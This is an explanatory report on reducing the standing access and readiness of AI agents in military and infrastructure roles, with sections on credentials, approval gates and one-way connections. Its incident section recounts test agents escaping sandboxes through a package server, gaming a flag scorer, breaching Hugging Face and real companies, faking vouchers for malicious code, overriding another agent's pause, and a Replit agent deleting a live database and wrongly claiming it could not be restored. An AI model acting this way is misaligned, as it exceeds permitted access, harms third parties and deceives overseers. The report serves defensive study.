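# Reducing the readiness and standing access of AI systems in military, security and infrastructure roles

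## What readiness and standing access mean for an AI system

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that it uses to carry out a task in several steps. Suppose a power company installs one at a generating plant. The company could give the agent a permanent login to the plant's controls, with write access, so that it can change a turbine's settings at any hour without anyone doing anything. Or the plant could send a copy of its sensor readings to a separate network, where the same agent can read them but has no access to the controls. To change a setting, the agent would then have to send a request to an engineer, who would review it and open access for that one job. The access would lapse when the job ended. Both arrangements use the same model, with the same skills and flaws, but they differ in how much people must do before its output can move machinery.

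Operational readiness is how quickly, and with how few further steps by people, a system can take consequential action. Standing access means permissions, credentials or connections, such as a permanent login, that stay in force whether or not a task needs them. The idea of lowering readiness on purpose comes from the debate over nuclear weapons, where "de-alerting" means adding steps or time before anyone can launch a weapon.

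Defence officials also use "readiness" to mean how mature a technology is. Their Technology Readiness Levels run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in real operations. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that this scale suits AI badly, because a model can reach level 7 (a prototype in an operational environment) and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A system's maturity also doesn't determine its operational readiness, since an operator can tightly restrict a proven system or connect an unproven one directly to the controls.

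### Access, autonomy, speed and the time to stop

Four things make up a system's operational readiness. Access is the permissions, credentials and connections it holds. Autonomy is the range of actions it may take without a person's approval. Speed is how long it takes to get from an input to an action. The fourth is the time its operator needs to stop it, withdraw its access and confirm that nothing it started is still running, and later to bring it back to full readiness. The definition includes stopping and restoring because they affect the risks and drawbacks of the other three. If an operator can halt a system and restore it within seconds, high readiness is less dangerous and low readiness is less of a handicap than if either step takes a week.

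An AI system's readiness and its standing access can vary independently. Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the US Army's networks, has software called NimbusAI that searches huge stores of network data to answer plain-language questions. According to the command's own account, *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), the software finds the threat and a soldier decides how to intercept it. However fast the software works, it only produces a briefing. A maintenance agent that ran once a night and worked slowly through its list could do far more damage if it held administrator rights over every machine a water utility owns.

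Autonomy can differ between two functions of one machine. At a military exercise in Morocco in May 2026, reporters for CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) watched a robotic vehicle that steers itself around obstacles once an operator has clicked on a destination. It carries a machine gun, which a person fires by remote control. The maker's representative said the company could automate the firing too, so the limit is a choice about what the machine is permitted to do, not a technical constraint.

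Access is different from autonomy, though the two are easily confused. An agent may have a credential that lets it delete a database and an instruction to ask before deleting anything. Its autonomy is nominally low, but only the instruction prevents it from deleting the database without permission, and that safeguard works only if the agent follows it. Withholding the credential would remove this particular risk.

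The time needed to stop a system can be the worst of the four even when a human sets the target. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes plans for a tool, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, that would copy itself onto nearby machines and report back to the Army as little as possible. Under that design, operators could choose its triggers carefully and still have no quick way to recall it or confirm that the recall had worked. It is not publicly known whether a working version exists.

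### Where AI holds these roles in late 2026

Maven is the largest publicly documented military case. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) traces it to April 2017, when the Pentagon set up a team to speed its use of machine learning, at first by labelling objects in drone footage. Google was the original partner and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built the platform now called the Maven Smart System. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), the platform draws on more than 150 data sources, puts yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and proposes a weapon for each target.

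Maven is very fast, but according to official accounts it has no authority to strike. The head of the US agency for satellite and map intelligence put its output at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. An officer at the Morocco exercise told CBS News that a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier took three minutes. A person still approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire. Palantir says humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The officer in Morocco also said that systems able to fire without a person in the loop already exist, but he would not say which real operations, if any, had used them.

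*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Pentagon officials' claims that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, and that its users had doubled since January from about 50,000. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) gives the official figure for the first 96 hours of that war as more than 2,000 targets, an average of about one every three minutes. These figures don't show how long a person spent on each approval, which one would need to know to judge how much of a check the approval was.

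Maven's spread also shows why it helps to distinguish people's access to a system from the system's own access. Until October 2026, only certain Marine commands could use Maven, over a single classified network. Under a new licence, every Marine command, including the reserves, can obtain accounts on any network it has clearance for. This lets more people have standing access to Maven but doesn't necessarily change what Maven itself may access.

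AI agents have begun to do work on the Army's networks that human analysts used to do. Army Cyber Command created a small task force in April 2026 to build them, and SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command* reports that 17 groups of agents scan the Defense Department's network every day. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* that it had not turned any of them loose "to assume risk on their own behalf". In October he said that all the work still had a human in the loop and that the command was gradually giving the agents more freedom.

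Speed makes close human supervision harder. Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, and that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). This is one commander's remark about one kind of work. If the figure is accurate, an agent could do roughly three months of a person's work between check-ins.

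The Army intends to go further with Project Griffin, whose first awards it planned for mid-October. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the Army's principal cyber adviser described agents that would detect an intruder and then act against it within parameters set by a human operator. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also includes a project to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to strike execution.

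In civilian infrastructure, operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. Engineers commonly draw it as a stack of layers, called the Purdue model, with the machinery at the bottom and the office network at the top. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, joined partner agencies from five other countries in issuing guidance that gives examples of AI at each level.

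| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers for a single process | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for a process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
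| 3 | Site-wide systems and data archives | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, analyse plant data and look for threats |

The agencies include potential uses of AI alongside established ones, so their examples show where AI fits rather than what utilities have installed. Narrow predictive models are used near the machinery, while language models and agents are mostly used at the top levels, often on data that has already left the plant. The agencies want to keep this arrangement. They advise owners to push data out of the control network without giving an AI system persistent access into it, and to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

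One of their worked examples, a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is similar to the power plant at the start. With that much warning, a one-day wait for approval makes almost no difference. A model inside a level 1 controller, which keeps a process in a safe state, does not have that much time.

### Automation that never asked permission

Machines have long acted without human approval. A protective relay trips a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when the current passes a set limit. Some missile-defence software can launch an interceptor before a crew could confirm what is coming. Industrial plants run on ladder logic, which switches outputs on and off according to fixed combinations of inputs, and on safety instrumented systems, which shut a process down when a reading leaves its safe range. All of these systems have very high readiness by the definition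 above, and hardly anyone would want a relay to wait for human approval.

The relays' record does not support giving a language-model agent the same level of readiness and standing access. A relay responds to one kind of input with one kind of act, and engineers can test it against nearly everything it will meet. An agent takes in text from many sources and chooses among whatever tools it has. It may also respond differently to the same input, because engineers usually build randomness into a language model's output, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out. An attacker can also hide instructions in the text it reads, which is known as prompt injection. Missile-defence software falls somewhere between the two, because engineers fixed its rules in advance but the situations it has to classify are far messier than the current a relay measures.

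The distinction also supports the case for lower readiness, because holding an agent back does not slow the relay. The agencies ask owners to make sure that any process an AI system runs can revert to traditional automation or manual control. Where a simple device already handles an emergency that needs a response in milliseconds, there is less reason to keep an agent permanently connected beside it.

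### Always and never

Some roles require faster action than a relay allows. Nuclear planners have faced this problem for decades. It is usually called the "always/never" dilemma, a name War on the Rocks credits to the political scientist Peter Feaver. A weapon should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise.

In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Feaver (2017) explained why nuclear weapons must be both reliably usable and secure against accidental or unauthorised use. If adversaries think a surprise attack could leave the arsenal unusable, they have a strong incentive to strike first. But a single accidental or unauthorised detonation might start an escalation that nobody survives. The United States therefore spends heavily on communications that would survive an attack, locks that keep a weapon inert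 without the right code, and procedures to check that an order is genuine. Measures that serve one goal can undermine the other. If the president lets lower commanders fire on their own authority, an enemy gains less by killing the president, but someone confused in battle is more likely to fire when nobody should. Feaver saw no single best balance and thought leaders must keep adjusting it as technology and the strategic situation change.

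For AI systems, the two failures are mistaken action and late action. A mistaken action is a consequential act that the system should not have taken, whether it made an error, was manipulated or went beyond its instructions. A late action is a needed act that comes too late because someone had lowered the system's readiness.

In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers apply reasoning about nuclear command to network defence. They argue that because network attacks can be fast and unexpected, and few people are trained to respond, defenders may need authority in advance, much as President Eisenhower gave it to nuclear commanders in the 1950s. They also note that a commander with such authority will also be able to make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain. Standing access creates the same problem, because a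 valid login makes a mistaken command indistinguishable from a correct one to the machine that receives it.

Feaver and Geers acknowledge that the analogy has limits. The United States has prepared for nuclear war since 1945 without fighting one, whereas its networks are under some form of attack almost all the time, and it tolerates a lot of low-level harm. "Never" is too strict a standard for many AI roles, because an agent that wrongly cuts off one office computer causes only a nuisance. Feaver and Geers also thought the case for granting authority in advance was much stronger for defensive weapons, which have only moments to work and may do less harm if used wrongly. By that reasoning, an agent that repels intruders is a better candidate for high readiness than one that seeks out targets, though a defensive agent that isolates the wrong server can still cripple its own side.

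An operator also cannot solve the problem just by choosing "never". Feaver warned of a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find work-arounds that their superiors do not know about. If every access request at the power plant takes an hour, sooner or later an engineer will leave the access open.

Lowering readiness prevents more harm than it causes in roles where the mistaken actions it prevents, weighted by their likelihood and severity, outweigh the late actions it causes and the time it takes from people each day. The generator with a month's warning easily meets this test. Network defence is a harder case. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, a senior Army communications officer, told TechRadar's source that the Army still defends its network at human speed while its adversaries work at machine speed. That is an argument for fast agents, but speed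 is only one component of readiness. An agent could isolate a single infected laptop within a second without having permission to touch anything else.

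## What AI agents have done with the access they had

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in which AI agents acted on computer systems they had no permission to touch. Nearly all of these agents were being trained or tested, which developers usually do in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where a model can run commands without affecting anything outside. Some of the agents had no permission to use the internet, while others had a connection that their operators had overlooked or deliberately allowed. A few agents in everyday use could change live records.

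### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

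The agents were supposed to have very little access, with no internet and no way to contact one another. They did hold a credential, shared among many runs, for downloading software packages from an internal server called Artifactory, which had its own internet connection to fetch them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used this server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

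Before the attack, OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run left the first message on 12 May, asking others for a missing file. Later that month, an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory out of service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had a new message board and were reaching the internet again.

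METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives the clearest picture of the scale in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them joined the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Most of the trouble came from tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever completed. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, which OpenAI's version did not do. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

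On 10 July an agent found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials, all with write permission, and shared them on the board. The agents gained administrator-level control across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after they began running commands on a first production server. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The agents ran code on 41 production servers, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI's network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

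Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. By Dubach's account, it cut off the intruders on 13 July. On 16 July it announced an attack by an autonomous agent without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. It connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity on its network. Its responders then stopped the ExploitGym runs and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work using that family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut that down too.

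### Connections that nobody had closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

Each of these agents was told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access. However, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the machines online, so the agents could reach the internet without having to escape from anything.

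Three versions of Claude behaved differently when they encountered real targets. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target company and attacked a real one with the same name, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. At some point in every run, it recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then concluded that the target was real and stopped without being told to.

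The earliest of these runs dated from April, but nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed for about three months, and neither did the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, suspended all its cyber tests that day, and had identified all three cases by the next. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much wider search brought the total to four incidents, all in tests from the same partner.

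The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber exercise 122 times in late July. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the article, AISI had allowed internet access on purpose and had disabled the filters that normally block malicious cyber activity.

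One agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The agents' activity began on 25 July, according to a passage of AISI's technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the activity about an hour later. AISI knows of no real-world harm.

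### Ordinary tasks with the same result

Many of these agents were in exercises that told them to break into something, which could explain their behaviour. The agent that entered an Australian government system in June 2026, by contrast, was working on a research question. OpenAI was training an experimental model to answer such questions from published sources, and had given it web access to do so. It had asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model had trouble finding the figures and then took unauthorised steps to get non-public material.

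The model entered a system that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records, and Australian officials said the portal was separate from the systems that hold those records.

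Nobody intervened during the access, which took place on 18 June. OpenAI found it in mid-August while reviewing old training runs. It told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, by emailing a public address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was not very sophisticated. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

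OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian agencies, some of it far less serious. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and they seem to have downloaded only public material. At Victoria's health department, they used an exposed key to query a reporting system, and OpenAI is unsure how much of what they retrieved was meant to be public. A single count of "breaches" therefore groups together very different incidents.

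Anthropic disclosed a similar set of cases on 9 October. Mythos 5 queried data that the public normally pays for, using access tokens that a local government's map page sends to every visitor's browser. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had instructions to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

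Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions prohibited creating accounts but did not cover forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody acted on it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and then stopped the test process, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The company describes the real-world impact of all the October cases as minimal.

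### Deleted records in everyday use

An agent that helps run a power plant or a military network would hold standing access to live systems, so the closest comparison is with businesses that already give agents such access. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent had write access to the application's live database and deleted its contents, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate the database its agent uses for development from the live one.

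In August 2026, Australia's signals intelligence agency warned the public about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed (ASD, 2026). The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and it could not put that customer back.

Both agents had legitimate access to the records they damaged, and the only safeguard was an instruction or an assumption about what the user wanted. The UK and Hugging Face incidents involved far more skill, but an operator deciding whether to give an agent a permanent login should probably pay more attention to the database and gym incidents.

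### How far the evidence reaches

The most severe cases came from tests with safeguards switched off, so they are a poor guide to how often a released product would do the same. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it reported in July, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own. The companies are judging their own products, but their claims are plausible because those safeguards are meant to catch hacking. The safeguards are less reassuring about the October cases, since an agent that submits a form too early does not look like a hacker. Several of those cases came up in regular use of the models inside Anthropic, according to Eurasia Review.

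The test tasks also differ from real work. One model had orders to capture a flag by any route, which an agent that monitors turbines would not receive. But the way the agents responded to blocked tasks might carry over, because an agent in a plant or a command post will also encounter missing files and failed connections. The model searching for figures on skin medicines and the agents stuck on unsolvable exercises both looked for another route when the approved one failed.

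Nobody yet knows how often such incidents happen. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, while Anthropic's July review found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. The gap reveals little about how safe either organisation's agents were, because the two organisations counted different things under different conditions. AISI gave every agent an open connection and a hard hacking problem, and included failed attempts in its count. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across all runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. For everyday business use, nobody publishes how many agents have write access to live databases, so the frequency of incidents like Lemkin's is unknown.

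The known cases are those that somebody looked for. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide since it began searching, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of further incidents that METR has documented across all the major AI companies. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and read transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that, beyond the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts, and that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in.

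Little is known about what AI agents have done in military deployments. On 12 October Lieutenant General Eubank of Army Cyber Command said that none of its agents "have strayed to this point", according to The Vanguard USA. He credited a tight framework, in which the command trains its agents in a sandbox, gives them few permissions, as it would a new recruit, and has human operators check their work on the network before the agents start the next task.

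This may well be true, as one would expect if close restriction works. But Anthropic could have said the same in good faith in early July, when its models had already broken into at least one real company. It learned otherwise only by reviewing its records. In the remarks The Vanguard USA reports, Eubank gave no number of agents or runs and described no similar review. And because the command is gradually loosening its restrictions, it could not tell from even a spotless record under the present rules how the agents will behave under later ones.

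### Which limit would have mattered

An operator could have applied four kinds of limit to these agents: less access, slower action, faster detection, or an approval gate, which blocks an action until a person authorises it. The table gives the limit that would probably have helped most in each case. These choices rely on hindsight, and some cases could reasonably be matched to a different limit.

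| Case | Limit that would have done most | What it might have looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Less access | A package server stocked in advance, with no internet connection of its own |
| Anthropic's July cases | Less access | Test machines that are physically offline, with a check before each run |
| Medicare statistics portal | Less access | An offline copy of published statistics for the model to search |
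| Replit's deleted database | Less access | A credential that works only on a development copy |
| AISI's test runs | Approval gate | A person's approval before an agent publishes code or contacts anyone |
| False police tip | Approval gate | A person's approval before any form goes to a real website |
| Gym waiting list | Approval gate | The user's approval before any change to somebody else's booking |

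Reducing access is so often the first remedy partly because, in hindsight, it is easy to imagine a barrier exactly where the agent got through. OpenAI thought it already had such a barrier. Its agents had no permission to use the internet, but they could reach a server that had internet access, and after OpenAI closed the route it knew about, they found another within about a day of restarting. An agent's real access includes whatever it can obtain through the machines it is allowed to contact. Removing a connection is more reliable than forbidding its use, but it also takes away the connection's legitimate uses, and the agents had that server for a reason. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff after its October findings, when it cut live internet access across its internal evaluations and moved some offline or dropped them, as described in The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access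 in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

Approval gates suit cases in which an agent used a permitted channel to do one thing it should not have done. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was in effect such a gate, although for somebody else's project. A gate has to be more than an instruction. Haiku 4.5 had been told to stop before submitting a form but submitted it by mistake, which it could not have done if submission had required a person's approval. The approval must also come from a person rather than another agent. According to OpenAI, one agent in the Hugging Face attack noted in its reasoning that running code on the company's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

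Slowing the agents down would not by itself have prevented any of these incidents. It could have helped at Hugging Face, where the agents took 13 hours overnight to get from one server to several groups of machines. A limit on how fast they could act might have stretched that to days. The extra time is useful only if someone is watching, though. Claude's break-ins went unnoticed for about three months, so an agent working at a tenth of the speed would still have had time to finish.

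Faster detection mostly limits harm rather than preventing it. AISI's agents were active for up to three days and its staff needed about an hour to contain them, whereas the Medicare access sat in OpenAI's records for two months. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, which let it report a newer intrusion in New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. The usefulness of an alert still depends on how people respond to it. OpenAI's monitoring raised one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff who looked into it let the run continue.

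Agents did some of the damage with access that never belonged to them or their operators. Other people had left the 14 Hugging Face credentials, the Victorian health department's key and the map tokens accessible and still valid. A person might have found one and ignored it, but agents that try thousands of possibilities in a weekend will find many more. A utility or military command that carefully restricts its own agent would still be vulnerable to other people's agents if its old logins still worked.

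## Permissions that expire and connections that run one way

An operator can issue credentials that expire after each task, which gives an intruder less time to use an old login. It can also build some connections so that no command can travel back along them. Both measures apply least privilege, the rule that a user or program holds only the permissions its current task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) credits Saltzer and Schroeder with formally stating the rule in 1975. The rule matters because any program may fail or come under someone else's control, and the damage it could then do depends on everything it is permitted to do, including things it has never needed to do.

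Most organisations follow the rule loosely. They give each employee the permissions that go with a role, because working out a new set for every task would take too long. Noyan argues that organisations do the same with AI agents, even though this reason doesn't apply to them. An agent's task arrives as written text, so software can read it and work out the necessary permissions before the agent starts.

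An AI system can have far more access than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers store code in repositories. One type of login token lets the assistant use about 40 tools in every repository its user can reach, and 16 of those tools can change things. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two tools, and neither has to change anything.

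### How an agent gets access for one task

Just-in-time access means permission that a system grants when a task calls for it and withdraws automatically afterwards. Six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) recommended the main parts of such a system for AI agents in May 2026, in ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. For the power-plant agent from the start, which now needs to change a turbine setting, the parts would fit together like this:

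1. The plant gives the agent an identity of its own, with its own cryptographic keys, and enters it in a register. Other systems refuse any agent or key that is not on the register.
2. The agent asks for access for a named task, such as write access to one setting on one turbine for half an hour.
3. A separate policy service compares the request with the plant's rules, which the agent cannot change. The rules may require an engineer's approval.
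4. If the request passes, the service issues a credential that covers only that setting and that half hour.
5. Each time the agent sends a command, the system checks its identity and permission again.
6. The credential stops working when the job ends or the time runs out, whichever comes first.
7. A log records the request, the decision and every command, in a place where the agent cannot write.

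The repeated check in step 5 guards against relying on a permission that is no longer valid. Hours after start-up, the engineer may have cancelled the job, or an attacker may have taken over one of the agent's tools, but a system that checked only at start-up will keep approving the agent's requests. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an invented company whose agent sorts customer-support tickets. The company adds a scheduling component without reviewing it properly and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, which lets them use sensitive account functions, and goes on to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

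Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and also concluded that authorization should be decided each time an agent uses a tool. A valid credential shows which agent is asking, but not that the person who set the task wanted this particular action on this particular system. The two main gaps they found in existing designs were enforcement at each tool use and a limit on what an agent's permissions add up to.

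Agents also hand parts of their work to other agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent should pass on only the access the smaller job needs, such as permission to read certain rows of a database. If monitoring flags suspicious behaviour, the system would cancel credentials all the way down the chain of delegation. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that some systems create, copy and delete agents so quickly that managing a permanent credential for each one would be impractical.

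### What expiry removes and what it leaves

A credential that lasts all year is valid for 8,760 hours. Suppose the plant's agent instead does 40 half-hour tasks a month and gets a new credential for each that lasts only for that task. It then has a valid credential for 20 hours a month, or 240 hours a year, which is 2.7% of the time. The rest of the time, a thief cannot use a copy of the last credential, and the agent cannot change anything on its own initiative.

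This assumes access ends exactly when the task does. GitHub can issue tokens that work only on named repositories, but they last an hour, and Parkinson and colleagues note that anything shorter needs extra machinery. Hour-long tokens for half-hour tasks would be valid for 480 hours a year, or 5.5% of the time. Cancelling a token early also takes time to take effect, because other systems may have stored the old permission and commands already under way will finish. A lag of five minutes after each task would add 40 hours a year.

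Cutting the hours a credential is live by 97% reduces risk by less than that. Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in the middle of a job, and a half-hour credential with the same powers would have let it do so just as easily. An attacker who controls the agent can also wait for the next task, or invent one and request access for it. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that expiring permissions limit exposure but not harm, since an agent can leak a secret within seconds. They would either deny the agent access to anything irreversible or require approval for each use.

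The benefit of short-lived credentials also depends on how often the agent works. An agent that monitors a military network around the clock always needs a valid credential, however often the system replaces it. Replacement still helps, because a stolen copy stops working within half an hour, but limiting what the credential allows matters far more for such an agent.

### Connections that carry data only outwards

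When a credential expires, the connection it was used on normally remains, and an intruder may find another way to use that connection. In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners therefore recommend that plants push data out to the AI instead of letting the AI into the control network. A computer inside the network selects the readings the AI needs and sends them to a storage area outside, where the AI reads them and the plant can audit what has left. If the AI recommends a change, the recommendation can go through the plant's existing approval procedure.

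A plant can enforce the outward direction in software or hardware. A firewall rule that refuses incoming connections is a software limit, which a technician can change by mistake and an intruder with administrator rights can switch off. A data diode is a hardware limit. It has a light source on the control-network side and only a light sensor on the other, so it cannot carry a command back to the control network, even if an intruder has stolen an administrator password.

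A connection used only to send data out can still let traffic in. Ordinary network equipment sends acknowledgements back to the sender, and only software stops it from carrying anything else back. Pushing a plant's data out over such a link is still worth doing, because the AI no longer needs a login, but an intruder could get in through the link, much as OpenAI's test agents got out through the package server.

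A diode also blocks useful traffic, including software updates and any commands operators might want the agent to send. It therefore suits monitoring and forecasting much better than control. If the AI needs access from outside, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to route it through the guarded entry points the plant already uses for remote access. They also warn that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, which could open a path from inside the plant. Owners should ask whether such a product can run on site without a constant connection, and should keep the ability to turn off its AI features.

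A one-way connection has two weaknesses even when the hardware works perfectly. The data it sends out is still sensitive, because network diagrams and equipment records can help an attacker plan, and collecting them in one place makes them easier to steal. People can also pass bad instructions back by hand, which is slower but still gets a mistaken recommendation to the turbine if an engineer types in every setting the AI recommends without checking it.

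### Advice to keep agents to low-risk work

The May 2026 guidance sets stricter limits on agents than any of these designs requires. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. They suggest first asking whether a repetitive process could be simplified or dropped. Organisations that do use agents should widen their access in stages and narrow it after failures. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment before efficiency.

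The most sensible reading of this advice is that low-risk work is the default and the guidance's other controls are the minimum for anyone who departs from it. Taken literally, the advice would rule out an agent with write access to a turbine, and probably the agents that already scan the US military's networks. But the same guidance recommends just-in-time credentials and human approval for high-impact actions, which would be of little use if everyone kept to low-risk work. The agencies also note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

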